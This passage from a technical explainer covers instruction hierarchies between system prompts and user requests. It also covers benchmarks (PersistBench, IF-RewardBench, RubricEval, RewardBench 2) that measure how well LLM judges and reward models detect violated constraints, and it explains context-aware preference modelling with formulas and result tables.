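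To check that their results didn't depend on one system prompt, they replaced the ChatGPT-style instructions around the stored facts with Claude-style or Gemini-style instructions on a 50-sample subset. The five models' failure rates showed no consistent change. GPT-5.2 deferred to stored beliefs in 58% of samples under all three prompts. Irrelevant facts influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in 38%, 38% and 50% of samples. With 50 samples, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so this check could easily miss a ten-point difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro deferred in every sample under every prompt, so the check couldn't detect whether a different prompt made it more likely to defer.

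The finding also covers only general-purpose instructions. Specific instructions about the stored facts did change behaviour. Telling models to ignore the facts by default reduced both kinds of failure but also suppressed useful personalisation, and telling them to personalise everything did the opposite. Asking the model to judge each fact's relevance and not to treat the user's opinions as truth achieved a better balance, mainly for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So rewriting the general description of an assistant may change little, while one precise rule about the behaviour in question can have a large effect.

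PersistBench also shows that a model can give system-prompt text too much weight. In one sample, the stored facts say that the user nearly drowned and fears deep water. When the user asks for documentaries about the deep sea, the models warn about the phobia instead of simply recommending films. Over the 18 models in the main test, the median failure rate for irrelevant facts was 53%, with GPT-5.2 at 4% and one Qwen3 model at 91%. These rates overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because a sample counts as failed if any of three attempts failed and because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that cause failures.

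### When the user's request should prevail

A fixed ranking doesn't mean that the system prompt always wins. Guo and colleagues define the rule in terms of acceptable responses. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the responses that all higher-ranking sources allow, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ those that satisfy the next source. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

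If a visitor asks the library assistant for an answer in Spanish, the model should write a short, simple Spanish reply without bullets, which meets both the request and the system prompt. Refusing because the system prompt never mentions Spanish would be a mistake. If the visitor asks for a bulleted list in Spanish, the formula taken literally discards both wishes, since no response can satisfy the whole request and the system prompt. Guo and colleagues' own description is more sensible, because it drops only the instructions that conflict, so the visitor should get Spanish prose.

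The ranking also doesn't settle whether there is a conflict. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids content about real public figures and a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. It concludes that the model should refuse if the system instruction has priority. That follows from the rule's wording, but a developer who wrote the rule to prevent invented scandals would probably be happy with the essay. When a rule's purpose is clear and the request doesn't conflict with it, following the user may serve the developer better. But a model will sometimes guess the purpose wrong, so the literal reading is usually the better default for rules about privacy or safety.

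Some rules are defaults that a user can override, and others are fixed. The library may ban lists because its chat window can't display them, in which case the model shouldn't use them even if a visitor asks. The rule to use language suited to a ten-year-old may exist only because most visitors are children, and an adult who asks for a fuller explanation could reasonably get one. The model can't tell from the rules alone which kind each one is. The developer can, and can remove the conflict by adding "unless the visitor asks otherwise" to the second rule.

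Text in the system prompt may also come from the user. Stored facts such as the fear of deep water are background information, and the current request is better evidence of what the user wants now. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns authority to each instruction instead of to a whole message, which suits such mixed prompts better than a ranking by marker. Finer rankings can still go wrong. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and puts per-user configuration above the user's message. If that level holds the user's saved settings, the model would refuse a user who once chose English and now asks for French. When two instructions come from the same person, the model should normally follow the later one, and Guo and colleagues give the same rule for instructions of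 equal rank.

The rules of the company that provides the model rank highest, so they can also protect users. If the provider forbids an assistant to deceive users about a charge, that rule overrides a developer's instruction to deceive them, and a user who asks for the true price should get it.

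## How well judges and reward models detect missed constraints

OpenAI's training on conflicts used programs to score responses, but most real system prompts need a judge or reward model to do the scoring. A violation that the scorer overlooks has no effect on the policy, as with the missing question in the library's Response C. A judge that catches only some violations still gives a useful but weaker signal.

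Suppose a judge checks each of $k$ constraints, and the reward is the share it counts as satisfied. It flags a real violation with probability $d$ and wrongly flags a satisfied constraint with probability $f$. Breaking one constraint then lowers the expected reward by

$$\frac{d-f}{k}$$

whereas with a perfect judge it would cost $1/k$. With $d$ at 60% and $f$ at 10%, half of the signal survives. If the errors are random, training on more examples can make up for the loss. It can't do so for a kind of violation that the judge never notices, because then $d-f$ is zero or slightly negative. If the judge actively prefers the violation, training teaches the policy to break the rule.

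### Ranking responses by their constraints

*IF-RewardBench*, which appeared in March 2026 and at the ACL conference that July, measures how often judges make such errors. It has 842 instructions with 5.4 constraints on average. Of these, 393 are single messages, 202 are longer conversations and 247 include a system prompt. Most of the instructions come from earlier benchmarks, including SysBench and IHEval. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. These are similar in style because they come from the same model, so a judge can't rank them simply by recognising which model writes better.

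Programs checked the constraints for which code already existed. For the others, two people judged each constraint independently and a third resolved their disagreements. These labels determine which responses are better. Let $j_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ satisfies constraint $k$, and 0 if it does not. Response $v$ beats response $u$ if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

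In words, the winner must be no worse on any constraint and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

In the library example, B beats A because both have the closing question and B also follows the other three rules. B beats C because only B has the closing question. The ranking rule can't order A and C, because C follows the three rules A breaks but lacks the closing question, and only the library can say how much that question matters.

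Reviewers then removed doubtful pairs, such as those where the losing response was better written or broke a shared rule less badly. They kept about 71% of the pairs, which left 9,145 pairs and 6,011 responses. The preferred response is longer in 49% of pairs, so a judge gains nothing by favouring length. The remaining pairs are fairly clear cases, and a judge that fails on them would probably do worse on closer ones. In training, a scorer also has to give A and C a number each, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it weighs such trade-offs sensibly.

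### Two ways to score a judge

F1 measures how well a judge finds violations. It combines precision, the share of flagged constraints that really are violated, with recall, the share of violated constraints that the judge flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can also be calculated for satisfied constraints, but that score makes judges look better than they are, because 74.6% of the constraints in the benchmark are satisfied. A judge that approves everything has a precision of 74.6% and a recall of 100% on satisfied constraints, which gives an F1 of about 0.85, even though its F1 on violations is zero.

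Kendall's correlation measures how well a judge ranks responses. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order, and about 0 for random guesses. Let $R$ be the number of pairs the judge ranks correctly, $W$ the number it ranks the wrong way round and $T$ the number it ties. When every pair has a true winner, the version of the coefficient that allows for ties is

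$$\tau_b = \frac{R-W}{\sqrt{(R+W)(R+W+T)}}$$

The library example has two ranked pairs, B over A and B over C. A judge that overlooks C's missing question gives B and C four out of four and A one out of four. It ranks one pair correctly and ties the other, so its correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The reward model from the first section, with its invented scores of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B and C, ranks one pair incorrectly and ties the other, so its correlation is −0.71.

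### Judges with a checklist

In the first test, a general language model receives the list of constraints and decides whether the response satisfies each one. The response's score is the share of constraints the model counts as satisfied. Here are the results for some of the 14 models and for a separate group of people who did the same task.

| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Kendall, all prompts | Kendall, system prompts |
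|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.761 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.619 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.352 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.127 |

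Qwen-3-32B scores 0.853 on satisfied constraints, but a judge that approved everything would do as well. It scores 0.336 on violations, below the 0.41 it would get by rejecting everything. Gemini-3-Pro does much better and is not far behind the humans, who are also far from perfect.

The two F1 scores also indicate which errors the judges make. If they came from all constraints pooled, they would imply that humans catch about 68% of violations, Gemini-3-Pro 60% and Qwen-3-32B 24%, while all three wrongly flag only 5% or 6% of satisfied constraints. These numbers are approximate because the benchmark averages F1 over instructions, but the judges are clearly too lenient. By the formula for the training signal, Gemini-3-Pro would preserve about 54% of the signal and Qwen-3-32B about 18%. Qwen-3-32B's low figure matters because developers often use small open models as judges in training to save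 money.

### Reward models without a checklist

A standard reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, with no separate input for a checklist. *IF-RewardBench* therefore includes a second test, in which the scorer must find the constraints in the prompt itself. The general models compared every pair of responses to an instruction, and *IF-RewardBench* converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. For comparison, the last column repeats the average with a checklist.

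| Scorer | Single message | Conversation | System prompt | Average | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
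| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-RM (reward model) | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 | – |
| LMUnit (reward model) | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 0.081 | – |
| RRM-32B (reward model) | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 | – |

All eight dedicated reward models score below 0.2. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, averages 0.133. If it never gave ties, that score would mean it ranked about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

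Only the general models had a checklist, so comparing this result with Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 would be unfair. But Gemini-3-Flash still scores 0.513 without one, almost four times the score of the best reward model. The checklist therefore accounts for little of the gap between the strongest general models and the reward models.

Dedicated reward models may generalise poorly, as the benchmark paper concludes, but the strength of the underlying model could explain much of the gap. Skywork-Reward-V2 has 8 billion parameters, yet it matches Qwen-3-32B and does better than Llama-3.3-70B. None of the reward models has more than 72 billion parameters, and none builds on a model as strong as Gemini 3.

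The test also helps the general models somewhat by prompting them to put instruction following first and ignore length, while a standard reward model has learned to predict which response people prefer overall. LMUnit's paper describes evaluation with "natural language unit tests", which resemble checklist items, but this test did not provide any. The results therefore show how well reward models perform in their usual role, but not how well they could use stated criteria.

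### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Without a checklist, Skywork-Reward-V2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score much lower on system prompts than on single messages, mostly because of 50 of the 247 system prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2 falls from 0.153 to 0.039, and DeepSeek-V3.2 loses almost half its score. The 50 prompts come from IHEval, and in them the user often asks for a format that the system prompt rules out. The benchmark reports these 50 separately, and the scores for the other 197 can be calculated from the published figures, assuming those are plain averages over instructions.

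| Scorer | Single message | 50 prompts from IHEval | Other 197 system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.189 | −0.454 | 0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.153 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-RM | 0.109 | −0.406 | 0.17 |

Most scorers do about as well on the other system prompts as on single messages. The negative scores on the IHEval prompts mean that those scorers usually rate the wrong response higher. If there were no ties, Skywork-Reward-V2's score of −0.489 would mean that it gives the higher rating to the response that breaks the system prompt in about three quarters of pairs. A policy trained on those scores would learn to ignore the developer's rules whenever a user asked it to.

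In one case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the response that followed the user's request. GLM-4.6's explanation mentioned the conflict but gave the user's request priority as the later and more specific one. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly here but made the same mistake as the other two in a similar case about bullet points.

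The wording of the test may have encouraged this. The general models had to choose the response that "follows the user's instructions better", without being told that the system prompt takes priority. But Skywork-Reward-V2 and Llama-3.1-70B-RM don't use that prompt and made the same mistake, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark also always gives priority to the system prompt, but GLM-4.6's reasoning would be sensible for a formatting rule that is only a default.

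A checklist avoids the problem because its writer has already decided which rules count. For the Algiers prompt, the checklist lists only the system prompt's requirements. This is probably why system prompts were no harder than other prompts in the test that used checklists.

### Constraint type, list length and response quality

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and on situation, which includes playing a given character. The gap between judges and humans was also widest for those two types. Constraints that depended on a condition or on a sequence of tasks were harder to check than those that all applied together.

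In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on single criteria and found that how hard each type is depends on the judge. GPT-4o was right on 67.0% of criteria about form, such as quantity and order, compared with 71.2% overall. For o3-mini, form was the easiest group, at 87.3% compared with 81.4% overall. Pan and colleagues describe format structure as hard for every judge, but they compare it only with other criteria about form. Compared with their overall accuracy, o3-mini did better on format structure and GPT-OSS 120B did about the same. Three of the four judges did worse than their overall accuracy on criteria about playing a role.

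Judges also ranked responses less well when the instruction had more constraints or the conversation had at least four turns. Responses from stronger models were harder to rank too, probably because they contain fewer violations and differ less from one another. As the policy improves during training, its remaining violations become rarer and perhaps subtler, so a judge that worked well at the start may miss a larger share of them later.

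### Reasoning, voting and one criterion at a time

Letting a judge reason before its verdict helps, in some cases a lot. Turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's correlation with a checklist from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts from the same model raised GLM-4.6's correlation to 0.484 but Qwen-3-32B's only to 0.296, and more votes didn't help further. Voting removes random errors, so Qwen-3-32B's errors are probably mostly systematic, which more training examples can't fix either.

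Agreement between different models is a better sign that a verdict is right. Pan and colleagues found that when four strong judges agreed on a criterion, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority verdict matched only 69.5% of the time. A developer could train on the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers or leave them out.

Another option is to ask about each criterion separately. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once, with reasoning in both cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on satisfied criteria and the accuracy on violated ones, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

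| Judge and method | Whole checklist | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 70.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 69.9 | 77.4 |

The benchmark's selection of criteria probably exaggerates the advantage of asking about each criterion separately. Four judges first evaluated whole checklists, and the benchmark kept only the criteria on which they disagreed. The judges then evaluated each of those separately. If they now agreed, their verdict became the correct label and the criterion joined the "easy" set. At least one judge therefore got each "easy" criterion wrong when given the whole checklist, while the correct labels came from the separate questions themselves.

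A further test by Pan and colleagues avoids this flaw. Three judges scored the same responses from a small Qwen model on another benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged whole checklists without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they answered separate questions with reasoning. That 12-point spread is still wider than the 5 to 9 points by which judges differed on ComplexIF. Separate questions seem to make judges more consistent, but they require one call per criterion, which takes a lot of compute when a training run scores millions of responses.

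Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then judged the criteria on which the earlier judges still disagreed, and the criteria they agreed on formed the "hard" set. On this set, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. On criteria from prompts with a system prompt, GPT-4o scored 49.5% and o3 82.4%. These are the most disputed criteria, so error rates on ordinary criteria are much lower. And o3 had an advantage because it helped decide the labels. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of 160 criteria checked from both sets, so differences between scores in the eighties may mean little.

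### An easier test with one added constraint

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of reward models. Its instruction-following subset has 160 requests from real users, each with one added constraint from the IFBench list, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. For each request, the scorer receives four responses, and a program has confirmed that exactly one satisfies the constraint. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

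Skywork-Reward-V2 chose correctly in 66.3% of cases, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 at 41.9%. *IF-RewardBench* later tested newer general models on the same subset, and Gemini-3-Flash (79.4%) and GPT-5-mini (71.3%) both beat Skywork-Reward-V2 (64.4%). GLM-4.6 scored only 51.3% on that subset, although its correlation on *IF-RewardBench* is twice that of Skywork-Reward-V2.

The difference most likely comes from what the two benchmarks test. In the subset, the single constraint comes at the end of a short request, and a reward model only has to check whether the response satisfies it. In *IF-RewardBench*, the scorer has to find several constraints, some of them subjective, and two responses may differ on only one of them. A good result on the first task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the second. The library's system prompt, with four rules and visitors who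 may ask for something else, is much closer to the second task.

Making a reward model larger didn't help on the subset. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same data. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4% and the one with 70 billion scored 41.9%, although the larger model had the higher average over all the skills they tested.

### Better judges and better responses

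A more accurate judge should also lead to better responses. The simplest way to test this is to have each judge pick the best of several responses. *IF-RewardBench* did this with 300 new requests from a chat platform and eight responses to each. Without a checklist, GPT-5-mini's picks satisfied 85.7% of constraints and Skywork-Reward-V2's satisfied 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, whose rankings on the benchmark were no better than chance, picked responses that satisfied 79.6%, which is probably close to the result of choosing at random. Compared with Llama's picks, the best judge gained about six points and the best reward model about two.

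A checklist lowered GPT-5-mini's result slightly, to 83.8%. With a checklist, several responses often tie for the top score, and the test then averages their quality, while a direct comparison can still separate them. This suggests that a checklist is more useful for finding violations than for choosing among responses that all look compliant.

The link between a scorer's accuracy and the result is weaker in training. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced worse policies. But once a reward model scored about 50% on the whole benchmark, higher scores made little difference to the policy's average over nine tasks. Those tasks cover much more than instruction following, so the average could hide a gain on constraints alone.

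Whether the reward model shared a base model with the policy mattered more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different one. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training method to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

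## Reward models that score a response in its context

Dedicated reward models may do poorly on *IF-RewardBench* partly because of their training data. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that when they began, no open preference dataset made the better response depend strongly on context. They built one and used it to train a context-aware reward model, whose score is meant to change correctly with the context.

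### Labels that rest on unstated assumptions

Suppose annotators compare Responses A and B from the library example without seeing the library's rules. Many would choose A, the 140-word list, because it is more thorough. Under the library's system prompt, B is clearly better. On the website of a university library that asks for complete checklists in adult language, A is better. This is a preference reversal, in which a change of context makes the better response the worse one.

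Pitis and colleagues explain such cases with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the best advice on etiquette depends on the country. Human annotators agree on only about 65% of response pairs, and some of that disagreement probably comes from people imagining different readers. Because the labels don't record these assumptions, a reward model trained on the labels learns a mixture of them.

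The proposed remedy is to specify the context first, then judge the responses in it. A developer who writes a system prompt has already specified most of the context. If nobody has stated a context, a person or a model has to supply one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Pitis and colleagues make the scores depend on the user's intent $i$, because a prompt only partly reveals what the user wants. If $u(i,y)$ is the value of response $y$ for that intent, then

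$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i,y_1)-u(i,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

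In this invented example, 70% of the people who ask about library cards are children, for whom B is better than A by 2, and 30% are adults, for whom A is better by 2. Within each group, the better response wins 88% of comparisons. But if annotators don't know who is asking and imagine children and adults in these proportions, B wins only 65% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those labels learns that B is slightly better and scores B higher everywhere, including on the university's website.

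Mixing contexts can also produce the wrong overall winner. Suppose only 40% of the visitors are children, but A is nearly useless to them, so B is better by 5 for children while A is still better by 2 for everyone else. B is better on average by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0.8$, but it wins only 47% of comparisons, because the outcome of a comparison depends very little on the size of the winner's advantage. Pitis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training in effect uses the Borda rule, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Once the contexts are explicit, a developer can choose another rule, such as maximising the average value or giving particular groups of users a fixed number of votes.

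### Splitting the error in two

A reward model that doesn't know the context can misjudge the responses within a context or assume the wrong context. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these two errors.

Let $\Delta_z$ be the true advantage of one response over the other in context $z$, and $p_z$ the probability of that context given the prompt. Taking the value of a response to be its average over contexts, the overall advantage is $\Delta=\sum_z p_z\Delta_z$. The reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat p_z$, so its overall estimate is $\hat\Delta=\sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z$. The error is the difference:

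$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z\Delta_z-\sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z$$

Subtracting and adding $\sum_z p_z\hat\Delta_z$ leaves the value unchanged but allows the terms to be regrouped:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z\big(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big)+\sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p_z-\hat p_z\big)$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_z p_z\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\sum_z\big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p_z-\hat p_z\big|}_{\text{inference error}}$$

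The prediction error measures how poorly the model evaluates the responses when it is given the context. The inference error measures how poorly it infers the context, and a wrong inference adds more error when the model's evaluations depend heavily on the context.

Here is the library example again, with invented estimates for the model. The advantage is B's score minus A's.

| | Children | Adults |
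|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model's estimate of the probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| True advantage of B | 2 | −2 |
| Model's estimate of the advantage | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The true overall advantage is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$, so B is better. The model's estimate is $0.4 \times 1.5 - 0.6 \times 2.5 = -0.9$, so it prefers A, with an error of 1.7. The prediction error is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the inference error is $1.5 \times 0.3 + 2.5 \times 0.3 = 1.2$. Their sum equals the model's error of 1.7 because every mistake in this example pushes the score towards A. When mistakes push in different directions, they partly cancel, and the true error is smaller than the bound.

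Now suppose a system prompt says that the readers are children. The inference error disappears, and the model correctly scores B above A, though by 1.5 instead of the true margin of 2. If the model ignores the system prompt and scores the responses for adult readers, it puts A ahead by 2.5, and the error in the margin grows to 4.5.

The bound is simple algebra and can't show that separating the steps improves a reward model. Without any context, all the difficulty is in prediction. If the context is "the preferred response is B", prediction is trivial, but finding that context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty shifts smoothly between these extremes, and that describing a context often takes people less effort than comparing many responses. The approach helps only if reward models are accurate once they have the context, which has to be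 tested by experiment.

### Data in which the better response reverses

In their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data, the context determines which response is better. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data from about 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer. For each prompt, it wrote two good responses and two specific criteria, with each criterion favouring a different response. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts. The second covers sales and supply chains, and is better if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry.

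GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to be critical and to expect most proposals to fail, then checked each example against a list of requirements. About 32,000 prompts passed. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implies the criterion without stating it. In the pizza example, one student is finishing a project for a nutrition class, and another is preparing for a business studies competition. After a further check, 10,167 prompts remained for training and 1,000 for testing, each with two criteria, two scenarios and two responses.

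A scorer that ignores the context gets about half of these comparisons right, however well it recognises good writing. To validate the labels, Pitis and colleagues judged 100 comparisons of each kind without seeing the answers, and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 97 with criteria and 95 with scenarios. They had filtered out ambiguous cases, so the comparisons are easy for someone who reads the context.

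They started from Mistral RM, an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 34,000 examples. The criteria and the scenarios each supplied 10,167 examples, with one of the two possible contexts chosen at random for each pair of responses. The remaining 13,333 were ordinary comparisons from another dataset, with a generic context such as "Overall quality", presumably to preserve the model's ability to judge general quality. Training took about eight hours on one GPU.

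The table shows how often each scorer rated the response labelled correct above the other one, when rating the two separately. The system prompts come from Lee and colleagues' Multifaceted data, which this reward model was not trained on. The response labelled correct is the one written for the given system prompt.

| Scorer | Criteria | Scenarios | Held-out system prompts | Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
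| Mistral RM, no context | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.894 |
| Mistral RM, with context | 0.867 | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.915 |
| Context-aware version, with context | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.787 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, with context | 0.925 | 0.811 | 0.687 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 0.901 | 0.748 | 0.640 | 0.860 |

The untrained model already benefits from a stated criterion. It does much worse when it has to infer what the reader needs from a scenario, and training helps more in that case. The scores of 0.985 and 0.962 are on new prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test examples by the same procedure, so the model could also have learned features of that procedure.

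The result on held-out system prompts is better evidence that the skill transfers. Errors fell from 32% to 21% across 918 comparisons, a drop well beyond chance. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, because Lee and colleagues didn't write their responses for such comparisons and some pairs may have no clear winner. A smaller reward model based on Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, also improved, from 0.761 to 0.968 on criteria and from 0.597 to 0.681 on system prompts, so the effect isn't limited to Mistral. However, Pitis and colleagues trained each version only once and did not release their code.

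The advantage over GPT-4 Turbo is less meaningful because GPT-4 Turbo scored each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, without reasoning first. Ties were broken at random, which lowers accuracy whenever two good responses get the same score. Newer general models also judge much better than GPT-4 Turbo did.

### Contexts that reverse the usual standard

A scorer could be accurate on RPR and still have a strong default preference, because both responses to each prompt are good. Pitis and colleagues therefore tested the scorers on ordinary comparisons, where one response is usually better, and added a context that should override that preference. The "nonsense" context is a request for a nonsensical response and for ratings unrelated to it, so agreement with the original labels should be about 0.5. The "negative" context is a request for bad examples, with higher ratings for poor responses,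 so agreement should be as low as possible. The comparisons came from Preference Bench and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models and vote for the better reply.

| Scorer | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.698 | 0.865 |
| Mistral RM | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.648 | 0.505 |
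| Context-aware version | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.452 | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.393 | 0.309 |

On Preference Bench, the negative context explicitly asked for bad answers, but the small Llama model still agreed with the original labels almost as often as it did with no context (0.865 against 0.883).

Training helped but did not solve the problem. Without context, the context-aware model agreed with 77% of the Chatbot Arena votes. When the context called for the opposite ranking, a full reversal would have lowered agreement to 23%, but it fell only to 52%. The context seems to have removed the model's usual preference without producing the opposite one. The larger general models reversed their rankings better on these real votes.

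The nonsense test is harder to interpret because its context also says that the response should not make sense. A scorer could reasonably prefer the less sensible response, as Llama 3 70B did on Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo's near-perfect 0.5 may be partly due to random tie-breaking. The negative test doesn't have this ambiguity, and it more closely resembles a system prompt that asks for something users normally dislike, such as a very short answer.

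### One profile for many requests

Each RPR criterion fits only one request, but a system prompt or user profile has to guide judgements across many. To test this broader kind of context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles and choose the response that each user would prefer for every RPR test prompt. One profile describes a reader who wants precise facts without embellishment, and another describes a reader who likes narrative and poetic language.

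With the full profile, the context-aware model matched these choices 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 70.7% for Mistral RM. GPT-4 Turbo, which had made the choices, matched them only 73.8% of the time. It had made them by comparing both responses at length, but in this test it rated each response alone.

GPT-4 Turbo also wrote profiles from small sets of a user's choices, and the context-aware model used these instead of the original profile. The table gives the average accuracy over three random sets.

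| | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five profiles | 0.528 | 0.637 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Profile 3 | 0.313 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| Profile 5 | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.672 |

Two choices recovered about 40% of the benefit of the original profile, and 32 choices recovered about 85%. The gain was greatest for users whose tastes conflicted with the model's default, such as Profile 3, who enjoys creative and metaphorical writing. Profile 5, which combines practicality, privacy, inclusivity and occasional humour, was harder to infer and apply.

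These users are unusually easy to learn, because the same model wrote their profiles, made their choices and then inferred the profiles from those choices. Pitis and colleagues also dropped profiles whose choices changed too often when the responses were reordered. Real people are less consistent, so 32 of their choices would probably reveal less about them.

### When the context is only a guess

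Chatbot Arena doesn't record why people voted as they did, so GPT-4 Turbo supplied the context in two tests. In the first, it saw the request and both responses, decided which response was better and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. In the second, it also saw which response the user had chosen, and wrote the criterion the user had probably applied. The table shows the agreement with 1,000 votes.

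| Scorer | No context | Guessed context | Context written with the vote in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 0.776 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| Context-aware version | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
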